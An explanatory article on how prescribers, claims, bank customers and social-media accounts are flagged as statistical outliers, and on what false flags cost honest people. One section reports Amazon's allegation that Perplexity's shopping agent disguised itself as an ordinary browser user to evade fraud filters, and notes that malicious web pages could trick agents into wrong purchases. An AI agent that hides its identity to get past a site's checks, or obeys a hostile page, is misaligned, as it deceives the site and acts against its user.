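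A patient's overdose is a more direct sign of harm than a high prescription count, but it is still weak evidence against a particular doctor, since the patient may have taken a drug the doctor didn't prescribe. Illicit fentanyl was involved in 75% of Tennessee's overdose deaths in 2023, according to the department's *Controlled Substance Monitoring Database* (2025), a report to the legislature. Doctors who take on patients with addictions also tend to see more overdoses, however carefully they prescribe.

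The high-risk label has consequences before anyone has found a violation. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires high-risk prescribers to take courses, display warnings about opioids and obtain written consent from patients on higher doses for more than three weeks, all at the prescribers' own expense. According to Ezel's *TN Opinion No. 25-01* (2025), the state's attorney general concluded in January 2025 that licensing boards cannot waive any of these steps that fit the prescriber's practice. By contrast, the statute requires the department to consider specialty and patients' ages when it asks the state's highest-volume prescribers to justify their figures.

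In 2026 the legislature made it possible to remove the label. According to LegiList's *HB 2572* (2026), the amended bill requires a prescriber to finish the courses and either stay off the list for two years or show that none of the overdoses involved a drug he or she had prescribed. By allowing the second option, the legislature conceded that the list can include doctors whose prescriptions played no part in the overdoses. The original bill exempted pain specialists altogether, but the summary of the enacted version in BillTrack50's *TN SB2279* (2026) doesn't mention that exemption.

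### CVS asks 42 prescribers to explain themselves

The pharmacy chain CVS instead asked the outliers for an explanation. Two of its executives, Mitch Betses and Troyen Brennan, described the review in a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, "Abusive Prescribing of Controlled Substances". CVS examined prescriptions from nearly a million prescribers between March 2010 and January 2012 for five drugs or drug types that people often abuse, including oxycodone, hydrocodone and methadone.

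CVS compared each prescriber with others in the same specialty and region. It set thresholds at the 98th percentile for the volume of high-risk drugs and the 95th for those drugs' share of all the prescriber's prescriptions. It also looked at how many patients paid cash and what share of those receiving the drugs were aged 18 to 35, and set those thresholds at the 90th percentile. Finally, it compared each prescriber's prescriptions for controlled drugs with those for ordinary drugs.

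Tennessee listed anyone who was extreme on any one measure. Requiring several signs together gives a much shorter list. If the four percentile measures were unrelated and a prescriber had to exceed all of them, only about 10 in a million would do so by chance (0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1). Real measures overlap, so the true number would be higher, but the calculation helps explain how CVS could start with nearly a million people and end up with 42.

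CVS asked the 42 in writing to explain their prescribing. It accepted six explanations and stopped filling controlled-drug prescriptions from the other 36 doctors. By CVS's own judgement, at least one in seven of these extreme prescribers was an honest outlier, even though it had already compared them with others in their specialties.

Not all of the 36 doctors were proven wrongdoers. Some never replied, and a doctor may ignore a pharmacy's letter on a lawyer's advice or out of resentment at being asked. CVS also had no patient charts to check the answers against, so the six may have included a convincing liar. Still, questioning the doctors added information that the prescribing data lacked. An honest doctor can usually describe her patients and how she monitors them, while someone running a pill mill (a clinic that sells prescriptions) has to invent an account that an investigator could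 later check.

The review did not settle whether CVS was doing enough. In December 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that since October 2013 it had filled unlawful prescriptions despite obvious warning signs and had kept its pharmacists from warning one another about particular prescribers. CVS disputed the allegations. A pharmacy chain can be sued for continuing to fill a dishonest doctor's prescriptions, but cutting off an honest doctor harms her patients.

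### How Medicare defines opioid overuse

Medicare's main opioid criteria flag patients, using fixed thresholds instead of percentiles. In 2013 CMS began reporting patients to their insurance plans if they received more than the equivalent of 120 milligrams of morphine a day for at least 90 consecutive days, from more than three prescribers and more than three pharmacies. The combination is meant to find people who collect opioids from several doctors, whether for their own use or for sale, and people whose doctors don't know about each other.

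CMS lowered the dose threshold to 90 milligrams a day for 2018, after the 2016 federal guideline advised doctors to avoid or carefully justify doses that high. Since 2019 the basic rule has covered patients who averaged at least 90 milligrams a day over the period they used opioids in the last six months, and who had either three or more prescribers and three or more pharmacies, or five or more prescribers. The dose threshold therefore has a medical basis, but CMS chose the numbers of prescribers and pharmacies partly to keep the workload manageable for the plans, which have to review every patient CMS reports.

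Doctors in the same group practice count as one prescriber, and branches of a pharmacy chain that share their records count as one pharmacy. This prevents many false flags. Without it, a patient who saw whichever doctor was free at her usual clinic would look as if she were shopping around for prescriptions.

The criteria also exempt patients whose high doses have a familiar explanation: people in hospice, palliative or end-of-life care, residents of long-term care facilities, and people treated for cancer pain. CMS later added people with sickle-cell disease, a blood disorder that causes severe pain. The cancer exemption originally covered only "active" cancer pain. CMS removed the word "active" starting in 2025, so that the exemption also covers survivors whose pain comes from a past cancer or its treatment.

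This kind of exemption handles the hospice doctor's problem better than a separate threshold for her specialty. Exempt patients are not counted, whichever doctor treats them, so a family doctor who treats dying patients in a small town benefits too. A dishonest doctor would have to falsify patients' diagnoses or hospice enrolments, which is harder than registering under a different specialty and leaves evidence. The exemption does not protect people with severe long-term pain and no listed diagnosis.

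When a patient meets the criteria, the plan contacts the prescribers and asks whether the treatment is appropriate before imposing any limits. It can then restrict the patient to particular doctors or pharmacies, or limit coverage of the drugs, but it has to give notice and the patient can appeal.

### What prosecutors do with the data

In August 2017 the Justice Department set up an Opioid Fraud and Abuse Detection Unit and assigned prosecutors to it in 12 districts, including eastern Tennessee. Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, said the unit's data could show which doctors prescribed opioids at far higher rates than their peers, how many of a doctor's patients had died within 60 days of a prescription, the patients' average age, and which pharmacies dispensed disproportionate amounts. The health department's inspector general used similar measures the same year. After excluding patients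 with cancer or in hospice care, it identified 401 prescribers with questionable patterns among those treating Medicare patients at serious risk.

Investigators use these figures to decide where to look. To convict a doctor under federal drug law, prosecutors have to prove that the prescriptions had no legitimate medical purpose or fell outside the usual course of professional practice. Since the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Ruan v. United States*, they also have to prove that the doctor knew this or intended it.

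In August 2004 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Justice Department agency that investigates many of these cases, endorsed a set of answers for doctors stating that the number of patients on opioids, the number of tablets and the length of treatment did not by themselves indicate a problem and should not be the sole basis for an investigation. The DEA withdrew the document within months and wrote in its replacement that each of these factors "may indeed be indicative of diversion", though not necessarily determinative. It added that the government may investigate merely on suspicion, or to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law.

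The DEA thus treats rare prescribing patterns as suspicious but does not treat suspicion as proof of guilt. That position is logically sound. But a DEA investigation is serious in itself, and an honest doctor might reasonably worry more than the agency did about being considered suspicious for prescribing unusually.

In a fuller statement in 2006, the DEA listed conduct that recurs in convictions. The list included prescribing large quantities and writing large numbers of prescriptions, but also prescribing without a physical examination, telling patients to use different pharmacies, using street slang for the drugs, and prescribing to someone the doctor knew was passing the drugs on. A hospice doctor would match only the items about volume. Evidence of the other conduct comes from witnesses, undercover visits and charts.

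### Risk scores for patients

Many American doctors and pharmacists now see a score when they look up a patient's prescriptions. The best-known system is NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health). It gives patients three-digit Narx Scores for opioids, sedatives and stimulants. The scores combine the number of prescribers and pharmacies a patient has used, the doses, and the overlaps between prescriptions over the past two years, with more weight on recent months. The system compares each of these values with those of other patients in the state's database.

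A Narx Score therefore mainly shows how unusual a patient's prescriptions are. The company says about three quarters of patients score below 200, 5% above 500 and 1% above 650. It also offers an overdose risk score, which comes from a model trained on overdose deaths and is closer to a classifier.

Patients can have a high Narx Score for many innocent reasons. A cancer patient may get opioids from a surgeon, an oncologist and an emergency doctor in the same month. In *Wired* in 2021, Maia Szalavitz described a Michigan woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue that lines the womb. The woman's hospital stopped her opioids and discharged her, and her own doctor then dropped her as a patient. She worked out that her score probably included painkillers and sedatives that a vet had prescribed for her dogs and the database had recorded under her name.

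The opioid score has had little independent validation. Gerald Cochran and colleagues (2021) compared it with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use, answered by about 1,500 pharmacy customers in Indiana and Ohio. They judged the score useful as a first screen, but it classed some low-risk people as risky and missed some who were at risk. The questionnaire measures risky drug use, so the study couldn't show how well the score predicts overdoses. The 2022 federal prescribing guideline warned that nobody had validated such scores against outcomes like overdose, and said they should not replace clinical judgement.

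Even a good overdose risk score would mostly flag patients who won't overdose, because so few patients do. Suppose one patient in 1,000 will overdose in the next year, and a score flags 80% of those patients and 10% of the rest. Out of 100,000 patients, it flags 80 who will overdose and 9,990 who won't, so its precision is 0.8%. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a conversation and a free supply of naloxone, which reverses overdoses. It would be very bad if a flag led a doctor to stop treatment, particularly since stopping abruptly can raise the risk of overdose.

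### The enforcers' case

Enforcers have good reason not to rely on complaints alone, because a pill mill's customers are getting what they came for and have little incentive to report it. Tennessee's lists of outliers included dozens of people who had never drawn a complaint, and no one can know how many deserved one without examining them. The department's review of dentists found three people who were later disciplined, but it also led to investigations of three others.

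Federal cases have been much larger. In April 2019 a Justice Department strike force covering the Appalachian region charged 60 people, 53 of them medical professionals, over some 350,000 prescriptions and 32 million pills. One defendant was Jeffrey Young, a nurse practitioner in Jackson, Tennessee, who called himself the "Rock Doc". A jury convicted him in 2023, and he was sentenced to 20 years in 2024. In the national health-fraud operation of June 2025, the department charged 74 people over more than 15 million pills and announced a new centre to combine its data with other agencies' data. These cases show that enforcers find serious wrongdoing. They are little help in estimating what share of flagged prescribers did something wrong, because announcements of charges leave out the leads that investigators dropped.

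Opioid prescribing has also fallen. In Tennessee, the quantity of opioids dispensed fell by 54% between 2017 and 2024, and the number of people who appeared to be collecting prescriptions from several doctors fell by 79%, according to the Tennessee Department of Health. Deaths involving prescription-type painkillers fell by 19% in a single year, to 422 in 2023. Across Medicare, the number of patients who met the original overuse criteria fell by 76% between 2011 and 2017.

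Monitoring probably contributed, but it was not the only change. Tennessee began requiring doctors to check patients' prescription histories in 2013 and restricted many new opioid prescriptions in 2018, while doctors everywhere were becoming more cautious. The fall in Medicare's count also started before CMS began reporting patients to their plans. A drop in the total quantity dispensed includes both prescriptions that should never have been written and prescriptions that patients in pain needed, and the totals don't separate the two.

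## Claims and payments flagged as possible fraud

CVS could compare prescribers with others in their specialty. Banks have no equivalent category for cardholders, so in 2001 the statisticians Richard Bolton and David Hand proposed finding an account's peers from its spending, a method they called peer group analysis.

### Accounts that used to behave alike

*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) gives the settings Bolton and Hand used for credit cards. The method has four steps:

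1. Take one account and look at its weekly spending over 13 weeks.
2. Find the accounts whose spending in those weeks was most similar.
3. Follow all of them for the next four weeks.
4. Measure how far the account has moved from the centre of its group, relative to how much the group's members differ from each other, and flag it if the distance is large.

Suppose an account and its peers all spent about £100 a week in the autumn. In December the peers average £150, with a standard deviation of £20. If the account spends £160, it is 60% above its own past but only half a standard deviation above its peers, so the bank leaves it alone. If it spends £250, it is five standard deviations above them. The bank could easily miss this if it compared the account with all its customers. If they average £300 with a standard deviation of £200, then £250 is slightly below average.

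Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, tested a version of the method on about 4,000 busy card accounts. They described each account by its average payment, number of payments and mix of shops. Every midnight they compared each active account's last seven days with those of 100 peers. They also ran a version that treated every other account as a peer, and concluded that the narrower groups could find frauds that didn't stand out from the whole population.

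About 6% of the accounts in this test had fraud in the final month. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, cite 0.04% of active accounts a month, so in ordinary use a far larger share of the flags would be false than in the test.

Peer group analysis flags a cardholder whose spending changes when her peers' spending does not, so it ignores shared changes such as Christmas shopping. A cardholder who pays for a funeral, furnishes a new flat or starts travelling for work may suddenly spend more, in different shops, and so may a thief with her card. Her peers' past spending was similar to hers, but the bank can't tell from that why hers has changed.

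Some people also have no good peers. Weston and colleagues measured how closely each peer group had followed its account in the past, which lets a bank skip accounts whose groups matched them poorly. Skipping them spares honest outliers some false flags, but the bank then needs another way to detect theft of their cards. Fraud among the peers can also make a stolen card look normal, so Weston and colleagues dropped the quarter of each group that had strayed furthest from their own peers.

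A bank can often clear up a false flag on a card payment easily. The cardholder is the likely victim of any fraud, so she has good reason to answer truthfully when the bank texts to ask whether she made the payment. Health insurers have a harder job because the person who can explain an odd claim is usually the one who gets paid for it.

### How Medicare compares bills

For years, CMS has sent some doctors a Comparative Billing Report, which compares their billing for a particular service with that of others in their specialty, in their state and nationally. Recent reports have typically gone to doctors at or above the 90th percentile on at least one measure who also bill enough for the difference to matter. CMS describes the reports as educational and tells doctors that receiving one does not mean an audit is coming.

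Doctors choose their own specialty code when they enrol in Medicare, and the codes are broad. Specialists in advanced heart failure and transplants, for example, had no code of their own until 2017. Before that, a comparison by specialty would have grouped them with general cardiologists, whose patients are mostly much less ill.

Hospitals have received a similar report, the Program for Evaluating Payment Patterns Electronic Report (PEPPER), which covers areas where Medicare often pays the wrong amount. One measure is the share of a hospital's stays for certain infections that it billed as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Medicare pays more for sepsis than for simple pneumonia. For many years, PEPPER labeled hospitals at or above the 80th percentile "high outliers". On measures that depend on how a hospital codes its patients, it also labeled those at or below the 20th percentile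 "low outliers", because a hospital can bill too little as well as too much.

A fifth of hospitals are high outliers on each measure even if all of them bill correctly, so one high percentile is weak evidence of incorrect billing. For example, a hospital with a large cancer ward may treat many patients with sepsis because chemotherapy weakens the immune system.

CMS has told hospitals that PEPPER does not identify improper payments and that they should use it to decide which of their own records to check. This is a sensible use of a percentile, because hospital staff have the charts and can find out whether the patients really had sepsis.

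### Checking detectors against known fraud

Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?*, tested a more elaborate monitor on 2,207 US hospitals and 7.3 million Medicare claims from 2017. They ranked the hospitals on unusual combinations of diagnosis and procedure codes, use of more expensive billing codes than similar hospitals, and high spending after adjusting for patients' medical histories. They then searched thousands of Justice Department press releases about fraud for the hospitals' names.

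The department had named 21 of the 50 highest-ranked hospitals, or 42%, compared with about 8% of all hospitals. This is a good result for a method that learned from no examples of fraud, but the 42% is only a rough guide to precision. The department doesn't catch every dishonest hospital, which would make the true figure higher. But Shekhar and colleagues counted press releases from any year, and some may have concerned conduct unrelated to the pattern that earned the hospital its rank, which would make it lower.

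Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2022) put the Cleveland Clinic first in an earlier ranking of hospitals, published in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection*. The result counted as a success because of settlements with the Justice Department in 2015 and 2021. The second settlement concerned a health system the clinic had acquired. The clinic's unusual codes did not match the reasons for either settlement, and the researchers stressed that their data provided no evidence of fraud by the clinic.

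Shekhar and colleagues estimated that treating a patient at the clinic cost Medicare almost $30,000 extra, about three times the average expenditure, even after adjusting for recent medical history. A hospital that attracts unusually difficult cases could produce the same figure. They argued against this explanation because the clinic's two closest peers, NewYork-Presbyterian and Beth Israel Deaconess, are also prestigious hospitals that do specialised work. Those are much better peers than an average hospital, but the clinic could still take more of the hardest operations than they do, even if all three treat similar illnesses.

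Roughly, the part of the method that uses peers multiplies each billing code's price by the difference between the hospital's use of the code and its peers' use, then adds up the results. Suppose a spinal operation pays $50,000 with major complications and $30,000 without (both prices are invented). If a hospital bills the higher price for 50% of these operations and its peers do so for 20%, its excess is 0.3 × $20,000, or $6,000 per operation. The method chooses peers using broad disease categories and patients' chronic conditions rather than the detailed billing codes, which a dishonest hospital would manipulate.

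In the 2022 version, this peer comparison alone matched the Justice Department's cases about as well as ranking hospitals by their average claim size. The combined ranking did roughly twice as well. A good peer group still makes a flag easier to interpret, because an investigator can see which codes account for the extra cost.

Other researchers have used the US health department's list of excluded providers, whom its inspector general has barred from billing federal programmes. Very few providers are on it. In the Medicare data that Herland, Khoshgoftaar and Bauder assembled for a 2018 paper, fewer than one record in 2,000 belonged to an excluded provider. A detector that flags 80% of excluded providers' records and 20% of all others can look respectable on a balanced test set, but at that base rate only about 0.2% of the records it flagged would belong to excluded providers.

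A high base rate also raised the precision measured in a Chinese test. *Medical Fraud and Abuse Detection System Based on Machine Learning* used 1,000 insurance records, of which 100 were known abuse or fraud. Among the 100 records that each method ranked as most suspicious, a traditional method based on percentiles and similar statistics found 24 of the known cases, and Isolation Forest, which looks for records that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest, found 47. If only 0.5% of records were fraudulent and both methods kept the same recall and false-flag rate, their precision would fall from 24% and 47% to about 1.4% and 4%.

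We can learn little about honest subspecialists from these tests. An exclusion list contains people the government caught, so it can't be used to tell which of the other flagged doctors had a good explanation. One technique seems especially likely to flag subspecialists. *Explainable unsupervised anomaly detection for healthcare insurance data* (De Meulemeester, De Smet and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that used a model to predict a doctor's field from the bills and flagged doctors who were hard to classify. This could catch a family doctor who bills for surgery she never performed, but it could also flag an honest doctor with a narrow practice who is registered under a broad specialty.

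De Meulemeester and colleagues, working with Belgium's largest health insurer, warn that billing data alone often can't separate fraud from error, waste or valid care. Their system therefore gives investigators the reasons for each score. *Data mining application to healthcare fraud detection* includes a check for honest outliers. It compares heart-failure care at similar hospitals in Lombardy, then checks whether the cases of an outlier's patients were complex enough to justify its figures before anyone investigates further.

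### Minnesota holds payments for review

Insurers usually pay a claim first and look for fraud later. In October 2025 Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, announced that the state would check claims before paying them for 14 high-risk services under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. According to the state Department of Human Services' page *Fighting fraud, waste and abuse*, the contractor Optum would verify that each service was necessary, properly documented and actually provided.

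The state had strong reasons to act. Federal prosecutors said that the state's housing stabilisation programme, which officials had expected to cost about $2.6 million a year, paid out more than $100 million in 2024. In September 2025 they charged eight people with defrauding it. Money paid to a dishonest provider is hard to recover and can't be spent on people who need care. Besides the review, Minnesota DHS closed the housing programme, audited autism providers and stopped admitting new providers to the high-risk services.

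The reviewers looked for missing documents and inconsistencies as well as outliers such as unusually high billing, according to *Optum begins Minnesota Medicaid audit*, from the trade publication Becker's. Optum also ran its analysis on nearly four years of past claims. Open Minds' *Minnesota Medicaid Audit Flags $1 Billion In Potentially Improper Payments* reports that the analysis flagged about $1.0 billion, of which $52.3 million, or 5%, clearly violated state policy. The state said that even those violations were not necessarily fraud.

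Fox 9's *DHS Audit* reports that the analysis flagged 90% of claims in the autism programme. A flag that common is almost no use to an investigator, because even if every improper claim were flagged, a flagged claim would be only 1.11 times as likely to be improper as a claim picked at random (1 ÷ 0.9). The state said the flagged claims didn't match clear policies or procedures. It acknowledged that some of the data and policies needed revision, and Minnesota DHS added that a flag "does not mean the service was inappropriate".

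The live review produced far fewer denials. The radio station KFGO reported that Optum and the state were processing 100,000 claims every two weeks. They denied more than 70 in the first cycle, or roughly 0.07% if that cycle was of the usual size, and flagged none of those for fraud. Shireen Gandhi, who ran the department, expected to catch more as the system matured. The prospect of a check may also have discouraged some false claims before anyone submitted them, so the low number of denials doesn't prove that the review was useless.

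Honest providers bore much of the cost. In December the department delayed payments to every provider in the 14 services. Providers told KFGO that the delay had caught them by surprise, interrupted payrolls and left patients without care. In a Minnesota DHS (2025) presentation, officials had set a goal of 30 days for the review but warned that it could take up to 90. An organisation that pays its staff every two weeks would have to cover about two payrolls during a 30-day delay and six during a 90-day one. A large company might borrow the money, but a small provider could run out of cash even if its claims were ordinary.

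The state planned to recheck all 5,800 providers of these services as well, partly through unannounced visits. In October 2026 federal officials presented the results as evidence of widespread fraud, saying that nearly a third of high-risk providers could no longer provide services. In its *Corrective Action Plan (CAP) Timeline* (2026), the department replied that failing to complete the recheck did not establish fraud. A provider with something to hide might fail to complete it, but so might one that had closed or missed a deadline.

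### From a bank alert to a suspicious activity report

Banks monitor accounts for money laundering as well as for the use of stolen cards. Their software raises an alert when, for instance, a customer suddenly receives large foreign transfers or moves money out as soon as it arrives. An analyst either closes the alert or passes it on for a fuller investigation. If the bank still has grounds for suspicion, it files a suspicious activity report, which in the US goes to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

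Under US rules, one ground for reporting a transaction as suspicious is that it is not the sort the customer would normally make and the bank, after examining the available facts, knows of no reasonable explanation for it. An analyst therefore has to look for an innocent explanation before reporting a customer merely for unusual activity. For example, the analyst should not report a large deposit from someone who has just sold a house.

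Banks close most alerts without filing a report. In a 2018 study, the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports. That is about one report for every 25 alerts, although several alerts can feed into one report and some reports start elsewhere. The median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports. The figures are old and come from a group that wants lighter rules, but few other sources cover both alerts and reports.

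The 4% doesn't measure the monitor's precision, because a report records a suspicion and investigators may use one without ever contacting the bank. Bolton and Hand point out that card fraud is discovered fairly early, while it can take years to establish that a transfer was part of a laundering scheme. A bank therefore gets little feedback on which of its alerts were right. It also has more to fear from a regulator if it misses a launderer than if it reports an honest customer.

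Honest customers who attract alerts include restaurants that take a lot of cash, migrants who send money home and charities that work in war zones. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two thirds of US nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers. Comparing such a charity with others in the same region would help. PA Consulting's *How to identify financial crime through unusual customer behaviour* notes that comparing customers with their own past doesn't work for new customers. That method would also flag a relief charity whenever a disaster made it send money somewhere new.

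People can lose money when authorities treat an unusual pattern of cash deposits as proof of guilt. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals split large sums into smaller deposits. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is itself a crime, even if the money was earned legally. In 2013 the US tax agency seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and had made many deposits below the limit. She said she thought she was saving the bank paperwork. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime, and the government dropped its case for keeping the money in 2014.

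Cases like hers were common. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined 278 of the agency's investigations into split deposits and found that in 91% of them the money had come from legal sources. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that transactions near $10,000 do not require a suspicious activity report unless the bank has some reason to think the customer is trying to avoid the rule.

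### AI shopping agents that look like bots

Online shops have long used fraud filters that look for signs of a human customer, such as how someone moves a mouse, how fast they type and whether they connect from a home or a data centre. Criminals use automated programs to test stolen card numbers or buy up scarce goods, so a filter may block anything that behaves like a program. That can include an AI agent buying groceries for its user, which may fill in a form instantly from a data centre where the same company's agents are shopping for thousands of other people.

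An honest agent could get past the filter by imitating a person, but then the shop would know even less about its visitors. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser disguised a shopping agent as an ordinary customer using Chrome. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user.

Several companies have tried to solve the problem by having agents identify themselves. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began supporting a scheme called Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its requests with a secret cryptographic key. The website checks the signature against a public key that the agent's operator publishes. Another program can copy the agent's name or behaviour, but it can't produce the signature without the secret key. Visa built its Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, on the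 same scheme. It lets a merchant check whether a visitor is an approved agent and whether it has come to browse or to pay.

A signature identifies the agent's operator but doesn't prove that the customer wanted this purchase. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent and to the customer's permission. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, uses signed "mandates" that record what the user authorised, such as a specific basket of goods or a purchase within set limits. In January 2026 Google and several large retailers introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol, a common standard for agents and shops that works with those mandates.

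These schemes let a shop treat two visitors differently even if they click in the same way. They don't show whether a thief set up the agent with someone else's account, or whether a malicious web page tricked an approved agent into buying the wrong thing. They also create a new kind of honest outlier, the hobbyist who writes her own shopping agent. Her agent may not be listed in a card network's directory, and a shop that trusts only registered agents will block it along with criminals' programs.

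## Accounts and writing flagged by online platforms

Social networks also have to tell honest users from automated ones, and they often do it by watching for unusual behaviour. In much of their moderation, however, a moderator or a program checks a post against a rule, such as a ban on threats, regardless of whether the user is typical.

Discord, a chat platform, made a mistake of that kind in 2026. Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, reports around 8,200 wrongful bans. Many of these users had uploaded pictures of grids, such as chessboards and spreadsheets. LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* explains that Discord checks uploads against a database of known harmful material, and that a bug let bans go ahead without the usual human review. The users hadn't behaved oddly, so a better model of normal use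 would not have prevented the bans.

Deviation from the norm matters when a platform judges an account by its behavior, regardless of what it posts, and when a school checks whether an essay reads like typical human writing.

### Scoring an account for automation

A bot is an account run by a program. The best-known public bot detector, Botometer, gave Twitter accounts a score between 0 (probably a person) and 1 (probably a bot). According to *Social Bots’ Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies*, Botometer used more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, contacts, timing, language and sentiment.

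Suppose an account posts every ten minutes day and night, follows 3,000 others but has 12 followers, and keeps repeating a few phrases. Each of these might have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest a bot more than a person. Botometer, which scores how much Twitter accounts resemble bots, learned such patterns from accounts that people had already labelled, so strictly speaking it is a classifier, not an outlier detector. A person can still get a high score by using Twitter differently from the humans in the training data. A high score isn't evidence of wrongdoing either, since many bots openly post weather reports or jokes.

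Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts, requesting scores every day for three months in 2019. The humans included 502 US and 516 German national politicians. The bots included 928 mostly English-language accounts, most of them openly labelled as bots, and 27 German ones. The remaining accounts came from a collection that Botometer's developers had labelled.

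Botometer's developers advised against treating every account above a fixed score as a bot, but many researchers did. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tried the 0.76 threshold from an earlier German study and assumed that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. Across all the accounts, recall was about 20% and precision 59%, which by the precision formula implies a false-flag rate of about 2.5%. When they used only the German politicians and the 928 bots, recall fell to 10% and precision to 24%, which implies a false-flag rate of about 5.6%.

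The earlier German study concluded that 9.9% of the followers of German party accounts were bots. A false-flag rate of 5.6% would produce more than half of that figure even if every follower were human. This comparison is rough because politicians are not typical followers.

The language difference also appears without any threshold. A randomly chosen bot had a 93% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen US politician, but a 77% chance of scoring higher than a German one. Both tests used the same bots, so the gap came from the politicians. These results are for Botometer's "universal" score, which was supposed to work in any language. The English-only score did even worse at distinguishing German politicians from German bots.

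Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76. Only one showed anything like automation, in that her Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. Most of the others were nearly inactive, and an account with hardly any posts gives a monitor very little evidence to judge it by.

Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 7.4% of the German politicians were above the threshold on some days and below it on others, compared with 0.6% of the US politicians. Researchers who checked a week apart would therefore get different lists of bots.

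*Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* reports that a later version of Botometer separated bots from humans almost perfectly in test conditions but could still misclassify accounts. Researchers have little chance to repeat the 2019 test on current accounts because Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023. After that, Botometer's developers could offer only scores based on older data. Some academic methods now look for groups of accounts that act together, which makes a single odd account less likely to be flagged, but fans and protesters also act together.

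Platforms now do most bot detection themselves, and they can see data that outsiders can't, such as how a user taps the screen. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* describes one sweep in which X removed 42,000 accounts. X told the British Parliament that it had suspended about 800 million accounts for manipulation and spam in 2024, according to Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026). If one in a thousand of those suspensions was a mistake, X wrongly suspended about 800,000 accounts. Outsiders can't work out the real number because they don't have the detection scores or a set of accounts known to belong to humans to test them on.

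### Limits on how much people do

Platforms also use simpler limits on activity. X lets an unverified account make 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, with smaller limits for each half hour, and follow up to 400 accounts a day. Social Media Today reports that the posting limit was 2,400 until at least April 2026. Someone who steadily posted 60 times a day was therefore far below the limit in the spring and above it soon afterwards.

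heise online's *X: Unverified users may only post 50 times per day* reports that several users have reached the limit, and that paying for a subscription is the only way around it. The half-hourly limits are hardest on people who post in bursts, such as someone commenting on a football match or passing on news of a flood. X describes the limits as a way to reduce strain on its systems, so a user who reaches one has to wait but hasn't been accused of anything.

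The spam policy of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, goes further and forbids posting, sharing or engaging with content "at very high frequencies", whether by hand or automatically. An honest person who posts very fast has therefore broken the rules, and Meta doesn't need to infer anything from the speed. Meta may also restrict slower accounts that show other signs of spam, such as repetitive posts. Those signs can be ambiguous too, since a volunteer who posts the same appeal for a missing child in 40 local groups looks much like a spammer.

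Some systems respond to a pattern of activity instead of a published limit. In May 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported complaints from X users who couldn't post or reply because their requests looked as if they "might be automated". Some of them had used the site for years.

### When platforms suspend the wrong accounts

A sudden change led Instagram to suspend the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, on October 17, 2026, the day of nearly 3,000 No Kings events. Meta first said the account had posted, shared or commented too often. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*).

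The next day, Meta instead attributed the suspension to the account's reading activity. It said a tool that used the AI model Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the usual volume. According to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026), the company said this looked more like a bot than a person browsing. An automated review about an hour after the suspension found that it was an error. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and the organisers didn't regain full access until 5:33 p.m., about four hours after the suspension.

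If Meta's second explanation is right, this was an honest outlier. Protest organisers have good reason to read far more than usual on the day of a national protest, and a fourfold increase doesn't seem extraordinary. But Meta is the only source for that explanation, and it didn't say which tool was involved or who was running it. Legum also points to other recent Meta "errors" that affected critics of Trump. Outsiders can't rule out another cause without the logs. The change of explanation also made it harder for the coalition to answer the charge.

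Election campaigns are also likely to have sudden bursts of activity. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) describes a dispute in Brazil in which President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its reach. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring Lula's opponent. The measures it listed for the electoral court included human review, within two hours, of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. This precaution is sensible because these accounts are likely to look unusual at a time when losing a few hours matters a great deal.

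A larger wave of mistaken suspensions hit X in March 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes suspension notices that cited "aggressive and random" reposting or liking, and "indiscriminate following". Some suspended users said they had barely posted. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that a bug in a new spam filter caused false flags for about 12 hours, and that X had restored 99% of the affected accounts.

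X therefore accused people of abnormal behaviour, but it didn't say what the filter had measured or which part had failed. Some of those users may have been unusually active, while others may have behaved normally and been flagged because of the bug. The wave is good evidence that X's spam filter can fail on a large scale, but weaker evidence about honest outliers.

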